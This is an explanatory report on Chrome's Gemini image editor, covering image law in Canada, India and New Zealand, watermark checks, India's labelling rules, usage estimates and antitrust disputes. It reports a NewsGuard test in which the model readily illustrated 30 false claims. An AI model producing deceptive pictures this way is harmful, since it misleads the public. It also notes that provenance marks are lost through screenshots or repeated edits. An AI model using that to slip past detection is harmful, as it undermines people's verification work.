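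The exception may not apply to AI edits, though it seems made for them. It covers only a new work "in which copyright subsists", and Canadian copyright depends on someone's skill and judgment. A user who typed "make it sunset" may not have contributed enough of either, and Canadian courts haven't settled the question. Canada also allows fair dealing for parody and satire, but that doesn't cover an edit that only makes the sky prettier.

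In India, the personal-use exception no longer applies once the picture is public. The remaining grounds for fair dealing are criticism, review and reporting current events. Indian courts have sometimes treated parody as criticism. New Zealand has similar grounds but no exception for parody or satire, so a joke version of a photograph is riskier there than in Canada.

Photographers in all three countries also have moral rights, which are separate from the right to sell copies. They can object to distortions of their work that harm their honour or reputation, and they may keep this right after selling the copyright. Turning a wedding photograph into an advertisement for a divorce lawyer might cause such harm, but editing in a sunset probably would not.

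Crediting the photographer doesn't replace permission, but a licence can grant it. Many photographs online carry a Creative Commons licence, a standard set of permissions. The "Attribution" version allows altered copies if the user gives credit and notes the changes. A "NoDerivatives" licence doesn't allow people to share altered copies. If there is no licence, it's best to write to the photographer and attach the edited version, so they can see what they are agreeing to.

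### A stranger's portrait

Editing a portrait requires permission from both the copyright owner and the person pictured. In India and New Zealand, whoever paid for the portrait normally owns the copyright unless they agreed otherwise, while in Canada the photographer normally owns it. A person's agreement to pose for the original doesn't by itself cover an altered version.

Data-protection law mostly exempts individuals who use a picture purely for personal or domestic purposes. New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 removes that exemption if the use would be highly offensive to an ordinary person, so even a picture that stays on the user's computer isn't always exempt.

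Publication carries more risk, and in Canada the rules vary by province. Quebec's Civil Code treats using someone's image for any purpose other than legitimately informing the public as an invasion of privacy. In *Aubry v. Éditions Vice-Versa* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an award of $2,000 to a young woman after a magazine published, without her consent, a photograph of her sitting on some steps in a public place. That photograph was genuine and not unflattering, so an altered one could easily make a stronger case. In British Columbia, people can sue over the unauthorised use of their portrait in advertising.

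India has no statute on the right to one's likeness, but its courts have given some protection, mostly to celebrities. In 2023, the Delhi High Court ordered several defendants to stop using the actor Anil Kapoor's image for commercial gain, including in AI-made pictures. A private person would more likely rely on the constitutional right to privacy, on defamation law or on a complaint to the platform.

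New Zealand doesn't recognise a general right in one's likeness either. Its courts allow claims over the publication of private facts, but these don't easily cover a picture of something that never happened. The Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015 is more suitable because it applies whether or not the picture is genuine. Under the Act, it is an offence to post something online intending to cause serious emotional distress, if the post does cause such distress and would also have harmed an ordinary person in the victim's position. The maximum penalty for an individual is two years in prison or a fine of NZ$50,000.

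Lawmakers have been updating the law to cover fake sexual images. Canada's federal offence of sharing intimate images refers to a "visual recording" of a person, so it is unclear whether it covers synthetic images. A federal bill of December 2025 aimed to settle this, and a member's bill in New Zealand had a similar aim. British Columbia's civil law on intimate images already covers altered pictures. Whatever the local law, Google's policy prohibits users in every country from making fake sexual images of people without their consent.

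### The two marks in an edited picture

Google marks AI images in two ways. SynthID is an invisible pattern in the pixels. Content Credentials are a signed record attached to the file, which can list the tools used and the edits made. Google (2025) compares the signature to the technology that protects online transactions. If someone changes the record without signing it again, software can detect the change. The signature shows who made the record, but it doesn't prove that the scene in the picture is real.

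The two marks compensate for each other's weaknesses. A watermark carries little information but is hard to separate from the picture, while a signed record can hold a good deal of information but is easy to lose. OpenAI now uses both for the same reason. The table shows what usually happens to each mark, based on Google's description of how they work.

| What happens to the picture | SynthID | Content Credentials |
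| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone resizes or compresses it | Usually survives | May disappear or become invalid |
| Someone crops it | Usually survives, unless little is left | May become invalid if the editing program doesn't update them |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Usually survives | Lost |
| Someone reposts it on social media | Usually survives | Depends on whether the site keeps the record |
| Someone alters it many times | May become undetectable | Survive only if each program updates and signs them |

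Pictures edited in Chrome almost certainly carry SynthID, because Google builds it into the output of its image models. They probably carry Content Credentials too, since Google treats Chrome's pictures as the work of Gemini Apps, but this is less certain. In *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced Content Credentials for Nano Banana Pro pictures made in the Gemini app, Google Ads and Google's service for developers on Vertex AI. In February, Raisinghani wrote that Google was coupling the two marks in its image tools, but didn't list Chrome among the products getting Nano Banana 2.

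You can test this with one of your own edits by saving it with "Save image as…" and uploading the file to the Gemini website. "Copy image" is unreliable for this test because it may transfer only the pixels, without the signed record.

### How to check a picture

Chrome can now check pictures for the SynthID watermark, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists it alongside Gemini and Search as a place to do so. In May 2026, Google (2026) announced that checks for SynthID and C2PA were coming to Search and Chrome. According to Search Engine Journal, the SynthID check was live in Search that day and due in Chrome "over the coming weeks". *Google is Bringing SynthID and C2PA Verification to Search and Chrome* (Sha, 2026) described the desktop version as starting with a right click on the image.

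For Content Credentials, the Gemini website is the safer choice. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* names the website and the Android app as places to read them, and promises the iPhone app soon, but doesn't mention Chrome. The check works like this:

1. Save the original file if you can. If you have only a screenshot, crop it tightly around the picture and don't combine several pictures in one file.
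2. Sign in at gemini.google.com, click "Add files" and upload it. The file can be up to 100 megabytes.
3. Ask "Was this image created or edited by Google AI?"

Google allows about ten image checks in any 24 hours. Gemini recognises SynthID only in content from Google's own tools, so the separate SynthID Detector is more useful for a picture that might have come from ChatGPT. The Detector also covers pictures from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. Google DeepMind opened it to everyone after a trial with journalists and other media professionals.

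A positive watermark check means that Google's AI made or edited at least part of the picture, but it doesn't show which part or whether the change matters. An estate agent's photograph could carry the watermark because someone removed a bin or added a window.

If Gemini finds no watermark in a picture, Google AI may still have created or edited it. Google's help page says that the watermark may be undetectable after many alterations, and that very simple pictures and very small edits may not carry one, yet the same page states that a picture with no detected watermark wasn't created or edited by Google AI. The exception for small edits may matter less in Chrome, where Nano Banana 2 redraws the whole picture even to remove a scratch. A picture with no watermark could also have come from another company's model.

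Google has watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). People used the SynthID check in the Gemini app more than 20 million times between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither figure measures how often the check misses a watermark or finds one that isn't there, and the help page doesn't give these error rates. The check is therefore better suited to confirming a suspicion that AI was used on a picture than to ruling it out.

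It also matters whether Gemini's answer comes from an actual check. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked AI chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it asked wrongly described an AI-made picture of an aircraft cabin window as real. That trial tested general answers, not watermark detection. If Gemini calls a picture genuine without mentioning SynthID or Content Credentials, its answer should be treated as an opinion, and the user should look for the original with a reverse image search.

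### India's labelling rules

India has required labels on realistic synthetic media since 20 February 2026, three weeks before Gemini in Chrome arrived there. The rule applies to "intermediaries", a legal term for online services such as social networks that handle other people's content. Those that don't comply risk losing their protection from liability for what users post.

The rules cover a picture only if it looks real and shows a person or event that viewers would probably take for genuine. They exclude routine or good-faith editing, such as colour correction and noise reduction, if it doesn't materially change the meaning. ThePrint reported that the ministry made the same point in its FAQ. Putting a neighbour in clothes they never wore or adding a crowd to a photograph of a protest would probably count as synthetic media. A superhero cartoon of the neighbour wouldn't look real enough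 to count. Adding a green sofa to an empty room probably falls outside the rules too, since the picture shows neither a person nor an event.

According to SCC Online (2026), a service that provides tools for making synthetic media must try to block unlawful uses, including false documents, intimate images made without consent, and deceptive pictures of real people or events. It must put a clear label on whatever it allows, embed lasting technical information about the picture's origin, and prevent users from removing either.

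Before a post goes live, large social networks must also ask the user whether the content is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and display a label if it is. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* gives the threshold as 5 million users. Someone who posts a Chrome edit mainly needs to answer truthfully. A platform can suspend users who break the rules and, where the law requires it, disclose their identity to a complainant.

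An invisible watermark isn't enough for a picture that needs a label. The rules, as quoted by Business Today (2026), call for a label with "prominent visibility" that lets people identify synthetic content immediately, and nobody can see SynthID without a detector. The small visible sparkle that Google has put on some pictures from the Gemini app may also fall short, because viewers have to know what it means. SynthID or Content Credentials could help with the separate duty to embed information about origin, although the rules also call for a unique identifier where technically feasible.

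In April, the ministry proposed a stricter label that would stay on screen throughout the content, Deccan Herald reported. This would mainly affect video, because a label on a still picture can't appear briefly and then disappear.

It's less clear whether Google must label the images Chrome produces. The minister Jitin Prasada told Parliament in July that an AI service's status as an intermediary depends on what it does, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). The human rights organisation WITNESS argued in *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) that the wording may be broad enough to include AI developers, but that in practice the burden falls on platforms that host content. A user can't assume that Google has already added any label the law requires.

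The deadlines for removal are short. The table follows Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*.

| What the platform receives | Time to act |
| --- | --- |
| A court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or a morphed image | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 36 hours |
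| Any other complaint | 7 days |

The first two limits used to be 36 and 24 hours, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*. Someone who finds a sexual or impersonating edit of themselves online should complain directly to the platform and say which kind it is, because that determines the deadline.

WITNESS supports fast removal of intimate images but objects that the three-hour limit also applies to alleged defamation. A platform rushing to meet the limit may delete a genuine protest photograph because someone has called it fake, and WITNESS argues that the tools for telling real images from fake ones are unreliable. It also criticises the rules for not requiring platforms to notify people whose posts they remove. IANS mentions a government appeal forum for users dissatisfied with a platform's decision, but the forum can't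 restore a news picture quickly enough to matter.

### Writing a useful label

Canada and New Zealand had no comparable general duty to label AI images when India's rules took effect. But both prohibit misleading advertising, so a shop or estate agent there can break the law by using a picture that misrepresents what is for sale, even if a label appears somewhere on the page.

A label only works if people see it. A Tech Policy Press article on disclosure noted that YouTube often puts its notice in the expanded video description, which many viewers never open. It also warned that people may stop noticing a general "AI" tag once it appears everywhere. PetaPixel's *Google’s Nano Banana Pro AI Model Further Erodes Trust in Photos* (2025) similarly questioned whether people scrolling through social media would take the time to use detection tools.

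It's better for a label to describe the change than to mention only the technology. For example, "Furniture added with AI; the room is empty" gives a tenant the fact they need. If other people are likely to repost the picture, it's better to put the label on the image itself, since captions are rarely copied with it.

### How readily the models produce deceptive pictures

In the clearest published test, NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands. The model produced pictures supporting all 30. The test took place in December 2025, about two weeks after the model came out.

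A sample of 30 false claims is small, but the model illustrated all of them, which leaves little doubt that it would readily do so at the time. The result doesn't transfer directly to Chrome, because Google built Nano Banana 2 on a different base model and may have changed its filters since. NewsGuard also requested new pictures from written prompts, while Chrome's feature starts from an existing photograph. Some of the claims weren't about real people, so the score doesn't measure how often the model will fake someone's likeness.

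Google's main public measure against deceptive pictures has been to make them traceable. It launched the SynthID check in the Gemini app on 20 November 2025, the same day as Nano Banana Pro. The check helps a journalist who already doubts a picture but does much less for people who see it in passing.

There is less evidence on abusive pictures. The developers who complained about blocked sleepwear were using the same Pro model, which suggests that Google's filters were at times stricter about clothing than about false news. That would make some sense, because software can detect bare skin from the picture alone, but detecting a false claim requires information about what really happened. However, a few forum complaints don't show how often the filter stops real attempts at abuse.

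### Whether one-click editing adds to misuse

Anyone could already save a picture from the web and upload it to the Gemini app, which accepts files for editing under the same terms. Chrome removes those steps by putting an editing command on almost every picture on the web. A critic could argue that this invites misuse, but someone who wants to fake a politician's photograph or humiliate a former partner will take the extra steps anyway. Chrome also ties each edit to a signed-in adult's account.

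The reply is less convincing for people who don't set out to do harm. Saving a colleague's profile picture and uploading it to another site takes several deliberate steps, and each gives the user a chance to reconsider. In Chrome, editing the picture as a joke takes one click and one sentence. Users may also overlook copyright, because a picture they never download can easily seem like part of the browser rather than somebody's work.

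The feature probably adds more careless copying and ill-judged jokes than planned deception. Google could test this by comparing complaints and blocked requests from Chrome with those from the Gemini app. Planned deception depends far more on how realistic the pictures are and how strict the filters are than on how many clicks an edit takes, and a change to the realism or the filters would affect Chrome and the Gemini app alike.

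## How far Chrome extends the model's reach

The March launch in Chrome didn't bring Nano Banana 2 to any new countries. By a rough estimate, it put the model's editing tools in the browsers of perhaps 15 million to 150 million more people. Google hasn't published how many of them use the tools.

### What changed in Canada, India and New Zealand

The Gemini app already offered Nano Banana 2 in all three countries. Chrome saved people an upload and put the model where they already look at pictures. To use the Gemini app, a shopper has to remember that it can edit photographs and decide that a particular photograph is worth the trouble. In Chrome, people who would never have thought of editing a picture can see the option in the right-click menu. That could matter more than the minute saved, but only usage figures could show whether it does.

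### How many people got the editor

A rough estimate for each country multiplies four numbers:

internet users × share who use a computer × share of those who use Chrome × share of those who are signed-in adults

The ranges below are rounded assumptions for 2026, not published measurements, so the results indicate only the order of magnitude.

| | Canada | India | New Zealand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
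| Internet users | 36–39 million | 800–1,000 million | 4.8–5.1 million |
| Share who use a computer | 60–80% | 8–20% | 60–80% |
| Share of those who use Chrome | 50–65% | 75–90% | 55–70% |
| Share of those who are signed-in adults | 25–75% | 25–75% | 25–75% |
| People with the editor | 2.7–15 million | 12–135 million | 0.4–2.1 million |

For India, the low figure is:

800 million × 0.08 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 12 million

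The estimates for the three countries add up to between 15 million and 152 million people. Both extremes are unlikely because all four factors would have to be low, or all four high, at the same time.

The share of signed-in adults is the least certain factor. Someone can be signed in to Gmail without being signed in to Chrome, and people who use only a work or school account don't qualify to edit web images. Google must have a good idea of this share but doesn't publish it. Raising it from 25% to 75% triples every total in the table.

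The share of people in India who use a computer is nearly as uncertain, and it affects the combined total most because India accounts for about four fifths of the low figure and a larger share of the high one. Published figures on computer use can mislead here because they often measure web traffic, which counts an office worker who loads hundreds of pages a day far more than a student who borrows a laptop once a week.

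The estimate leaves out phones, which most Indian internet users rely on. The Android launch there in October may therefore have mattered more than the March one, even though it covers only phones set to English. If 700 million people in India use Android phones and one in ten meets the conditions, the launch made the editor available on 70 million people's phones, though some of them already had it on a computer.

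### Why the Gemini and Chrome totals can't be added

When Gemini in Chrome reached the three countries, the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*. The estimate for the three countries is between 2% and 20% of that number, but it includes people who could edit a picture in Chrome, while the app's total includes only people who used the app. A single use in the past month is enough to be counted in that total, according to Ars Technica, cited in The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users*.

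Estimates for Chrome are much larger and less consistent. Dean's *Google Chrome Statistics* puts it at 3.83 billion users. PYMNTS's *Google Embeds AI Into Chrome for 3.5 Billion Users* refers to users in its headline but devices in its text, and one person may own several devices. The news aggregator Briefly cites an estimate from the research firm Sensor Tower of about 2.8 billion users on mobile alone.

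Adding a billion Gemini users to 3.8 billion Chrome users would count many people twice, because anyone who opens the Gemini website in Chrome is in both totals. Most Chrome users also can't edit web images in the browser, because they use Chrome on a phone in a country without the feature, live in the European Union, or don't meet the other conditions.

It is unclear which total includes people who use only the side panel. 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025) interpreted Google's count as covering only the stand-alone app, and The Next Web read the August 2026 figure the same way. PYMNTS described the 750 million as users "across its surfaces". Google's own wording, "our Gemini App", favours the narrower reading.

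### How many people use it

Google has not published how many people use Gemini in Chrome or how many images they make there. The nearest figures cover the model or Gemini as a whole. In April, Pichai said in *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) that Nano Banana 2 had reached one billion images in nearly half the time the first model took. In August, Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reported that Gemini produced more than 150 million images a day.

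That daily figure comes to about 4.5 billion images a month, or 4.5 for each of the app's billion users. Chrome's contribution could be small by comparison. If one in twenty of the people who got the editor in March used it and made images at that average rate, they would make between 3.4 million and 34 million images a month, less than 1% of Gemini's output. If half of them used it, the share could reach about 8%. No evidence supports either rate of use.

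Google publishes usage figures for some assistants in its other products. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that more than 140 million people used Ask YouTube in June to get answers about videos. He also reported more than a billion monthly users for AI Mode, but gave no comparable figure for Gemini in Chrome. Companies tend to announce their most flattering numbers, so the omission is a weak sign that use was modest. Gemini in Chrome had also only just reached many of its countries, so a figure for June would have been early.

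### What the first Nano Banana did for the Gemini app

Google's release of the first Nano Banana in August 2025 provides the best evidence that an image model can attract users. The table combines figures from 9to5Google, The Next Web, Google's earnings remarks and SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), among others.

| Date of figure | Monthly users of the Gemini app | Image launches since the previous figure |
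| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 350 million | |
| May 2025 | 400 million | |
| July 2025 | 450 million | |
| October 2025 | 650 million | First Nano Banana |
| February 2026 | 750 million | Nano Banana Pro; image editing in Chrome in the US |
| May 2026 | 900 million | Nano Banana 2; Chrome's first launches abroad |
| July 2026 | 950 million | More Chrome launches abroad |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | |

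The app had been gaining about 25 million users a month, but between July and October 2025 it gained about 67 million a month. At the earlier rate, it would have had about 525 million users in October instead of about 650 million.

Briefly's *Watch out ChatGPT! Google's Gemini is catching up* attributes the jump partly to Nano Banana. Google credited the model with 23 million new users in September, according to 9to5Google. That is less than a fifth of the extra 125 million, although Google gave its figure well before the end of the period. Students returning from holidays and other changes to the app could account for some of the rest. Google later linked heavier use of the app to Gemini 3, its general model, so images weren't the only attraction.

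This may not carry over to Chrome. The first Nano Banana let people do something new, and they had to go to Gemini to try it. Nano Banana 2 improved a model they could already use, and Chrome offered another way to reach it. The Gemini app also works on phones, where people take most of their photographs and share the results. In March, Chrome's editor worked only on computers, as far as Google's instructions show.

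The app's growth since then doesn't show any effect from Chrome. It gained users faster between February and May 2026 than in the previous few months, but Nano Banana 2 came out in the app itself at the start of that period. By late October the total was still "1B+", according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Even if the editor became very popular, the app's total might not change, because many people using the editor would already be Gemini users.

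### Where Google launched it next

Google extended Gemini in Chrome to parts of Asia and the Pacific in the spring. By August, its list of supported countries included Australia, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam.

Latin America, Africa and the Middle East followed on 10 June. The assistant was then available in nearly every region, with the "rather large exception of Europe" (Dent, 2026, *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East*). The next day, HVG complained in the headline of its Hungarian report, *Megint kihagyta az Európai Uniót a Google a Chrome frissítéséből* (2026), that Google had left out the EU again. Dsilva announced the desktop version for the United Kingdom on 14 July.

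These launches probably brought the editor to many more people than the March one did. Brazil, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico and Nigeria all have large online populations, though in some of them, as in India, people go online mainly by phone.

### Why the European Union is missing

No EU country was on Google's list in August or September, and Google doesn't appear to have announced a launch there since. Neither Google nor the European Commission seems to have explained the delay publicly.

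The list suggests a legal reason. It includes Serbia, Ukraine and Bosnia and Herzegovina, which border the EU but don't belong to it. It also includes French Polynesia and New Caledonia, French territories outside the EU, but omits Martinique and Réunion, which are French and inside it. A shortage of translations or servers wouldn't produce that pattern. Norway, Iceland and Switzerland are also missing even though they aren't in the EU, but companies often group them with it when planning for its rules.

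The most likely candidate is the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that limits how the largest technology companies can favour their own services. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings over Gemini's special access to Android, as Android Authority's *EU warns Google* (2026) reported. Google feared that giving rivals this access could compromise users' security and privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Faces EU Pressure to Open Up Android to Gemini Rivals* (2026). On 16 July, the Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has.

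The order covers Android phones, so it doesn't stop Google from launching a side panel on computers. But Google could reasonably expect a similar demand. If Gemini in Chrome can read the page, take a screenshot and add a command to the menu for every picture, a rival might ask for the same abilities and an equally prominent button.

MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reports that Apple's new Siri AI won't be available in the EU when iOS 27 launches because of the Act's rules on equal access. Google took the opposite course on Android, where it launched Gemini first and dealt with the regulators afterwards. That makes it less likely that the law alone would keep Google out, though the Android case may have made Google more cautious about Chrome.

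Privacy law may also be a reason, since Gemini in Chrome collects the contents of web pages. But Britain kept most of the EU's data-protection rules after Brexit, and Google launched there in July. Privacy law explains less of the gap than the Digital Markets Act does, unless Google expects EU regulators to be stricter than British ones.

Google would reach many more people if it launched the editor in the EU. If the EU has about 400 million internet users and the Canadian percentages apply, a launch there would give the editor to between 30 million and 156 million people, at least as many as in the three March countries combined. People in the EU can already use Nano Banana models in the Gemini app, so a launch would mostly add convenience, as it did in Canada in March.

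### The dispute over distribution

Google argues that building AI into Chrome saves people effort. D'Silva presented the March features as a way to get help "without ever having to switch tabs". Pichai describes Google's products in general as a way to bring AI to billions of people. Anyone who edits web images often does save effort, and a user who doesn't want the feature can hide the button.

Rivals and regulators object that the same convenience gives Google an advantage it didn't earn by making a better assistant. Chrome has about 65% of the world's browser market, according to StatCounter figures quoted by PYMNTS. The Next Web points out that Gemini comes with Android, Search, Chrome and Workspace, each of which already had a billion users, while people had to seek out ChatGPT. If most people use whatever is in front of them, they could end up using Chrome's built-in image editor even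 when another company's is slightly better.

Both arguments can be right, because Google gains its advantage by saving users effort. The disagreement is mostly about whether rivals can offer the same convenience. They can come fairly close on technical access, since Chrome lets extensions read pages and add commands to the right-click menu, and ChatGPT's extension already works in a side panel. But people have to find and install an extension, while Gemini's button arrives with a browser update. Google's panel can also do some things that ordinary extensions can't.

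US data on AI use fit either view. Gemini's share of prompts across seven assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%, according to figures from the research firm Comscore that Rijo quotes. Google added the side panel to Chrome at the end of January, so the browser may have helped. But the other five assistants gained seven points between them, which Chrome can't explain. Comscore also didn't disclose the size of its panels or its margins of error.

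The Commission is responding by making the dominant company share its access. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the July decisions would help smaller search engines and AI assistants "to compete and provide that choice" (European Commission, 2026). In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, the economist Scott Morton (2026) argues that such sharing would make it more rewarding to found or invest in an AI company in Europe. Her paper concerns Article 6(7) of the Act, which covers operating systems and virtual assistants. Applying the same principle to a desktop browser would need a further legal step.

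Equal access wouldn't determine which assistant gets the button people see first. A screen asking users to choose an assistant would address that more directly, but it would add a step to a feature meant to remove steps. One useful test would be to show some Chrome users such a screen and count how many still chose Gemini. If nearly all did, the default position would matter less than rivals claim.

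### What the US court decided about Chrome

After a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, the US Justice Department tried to remove the advantage by asking for a forced sale of Chrome. Google opposed the sale, and Smith (2025) reported its case in *Google says Chrome will suffer if it’s forced to sell*. Parisa Tabriz, Chrome's general manager, testified at the hearing in April 2025. In August, the AI company Perplexity offered $34.5 billion for Chrome, according to Fortune.

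On 2 September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google could keep Chrome but had to share some of its search data with competitors. He also banned exclusive distribution deals for Search, Chrome and the Gemini app, so Google can't make a phone manufacturer promise to carry Gemini and no other assistant. The ban applies to contracts with other companies, so Google could still put Gemini in its own browser and, six months after the ruling, bring the side panel to three more countries.

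Both sides have appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states also want the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine on phones. They argue that Google can otherwise use the profits of its past conduct to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding, arguing that it won its position by competing fairly.

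The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They disagree about how to carry out the existing order, and Google has told the lower court that the government's proposals go beyond what the judge intended.

The payments disputed in the appeal are for search, so Gemini could stay in Chrome even if the enforcers win on that issue. If the court overturns the monopoly finding, the ban on exclusive deals for Gemini would probably end too.
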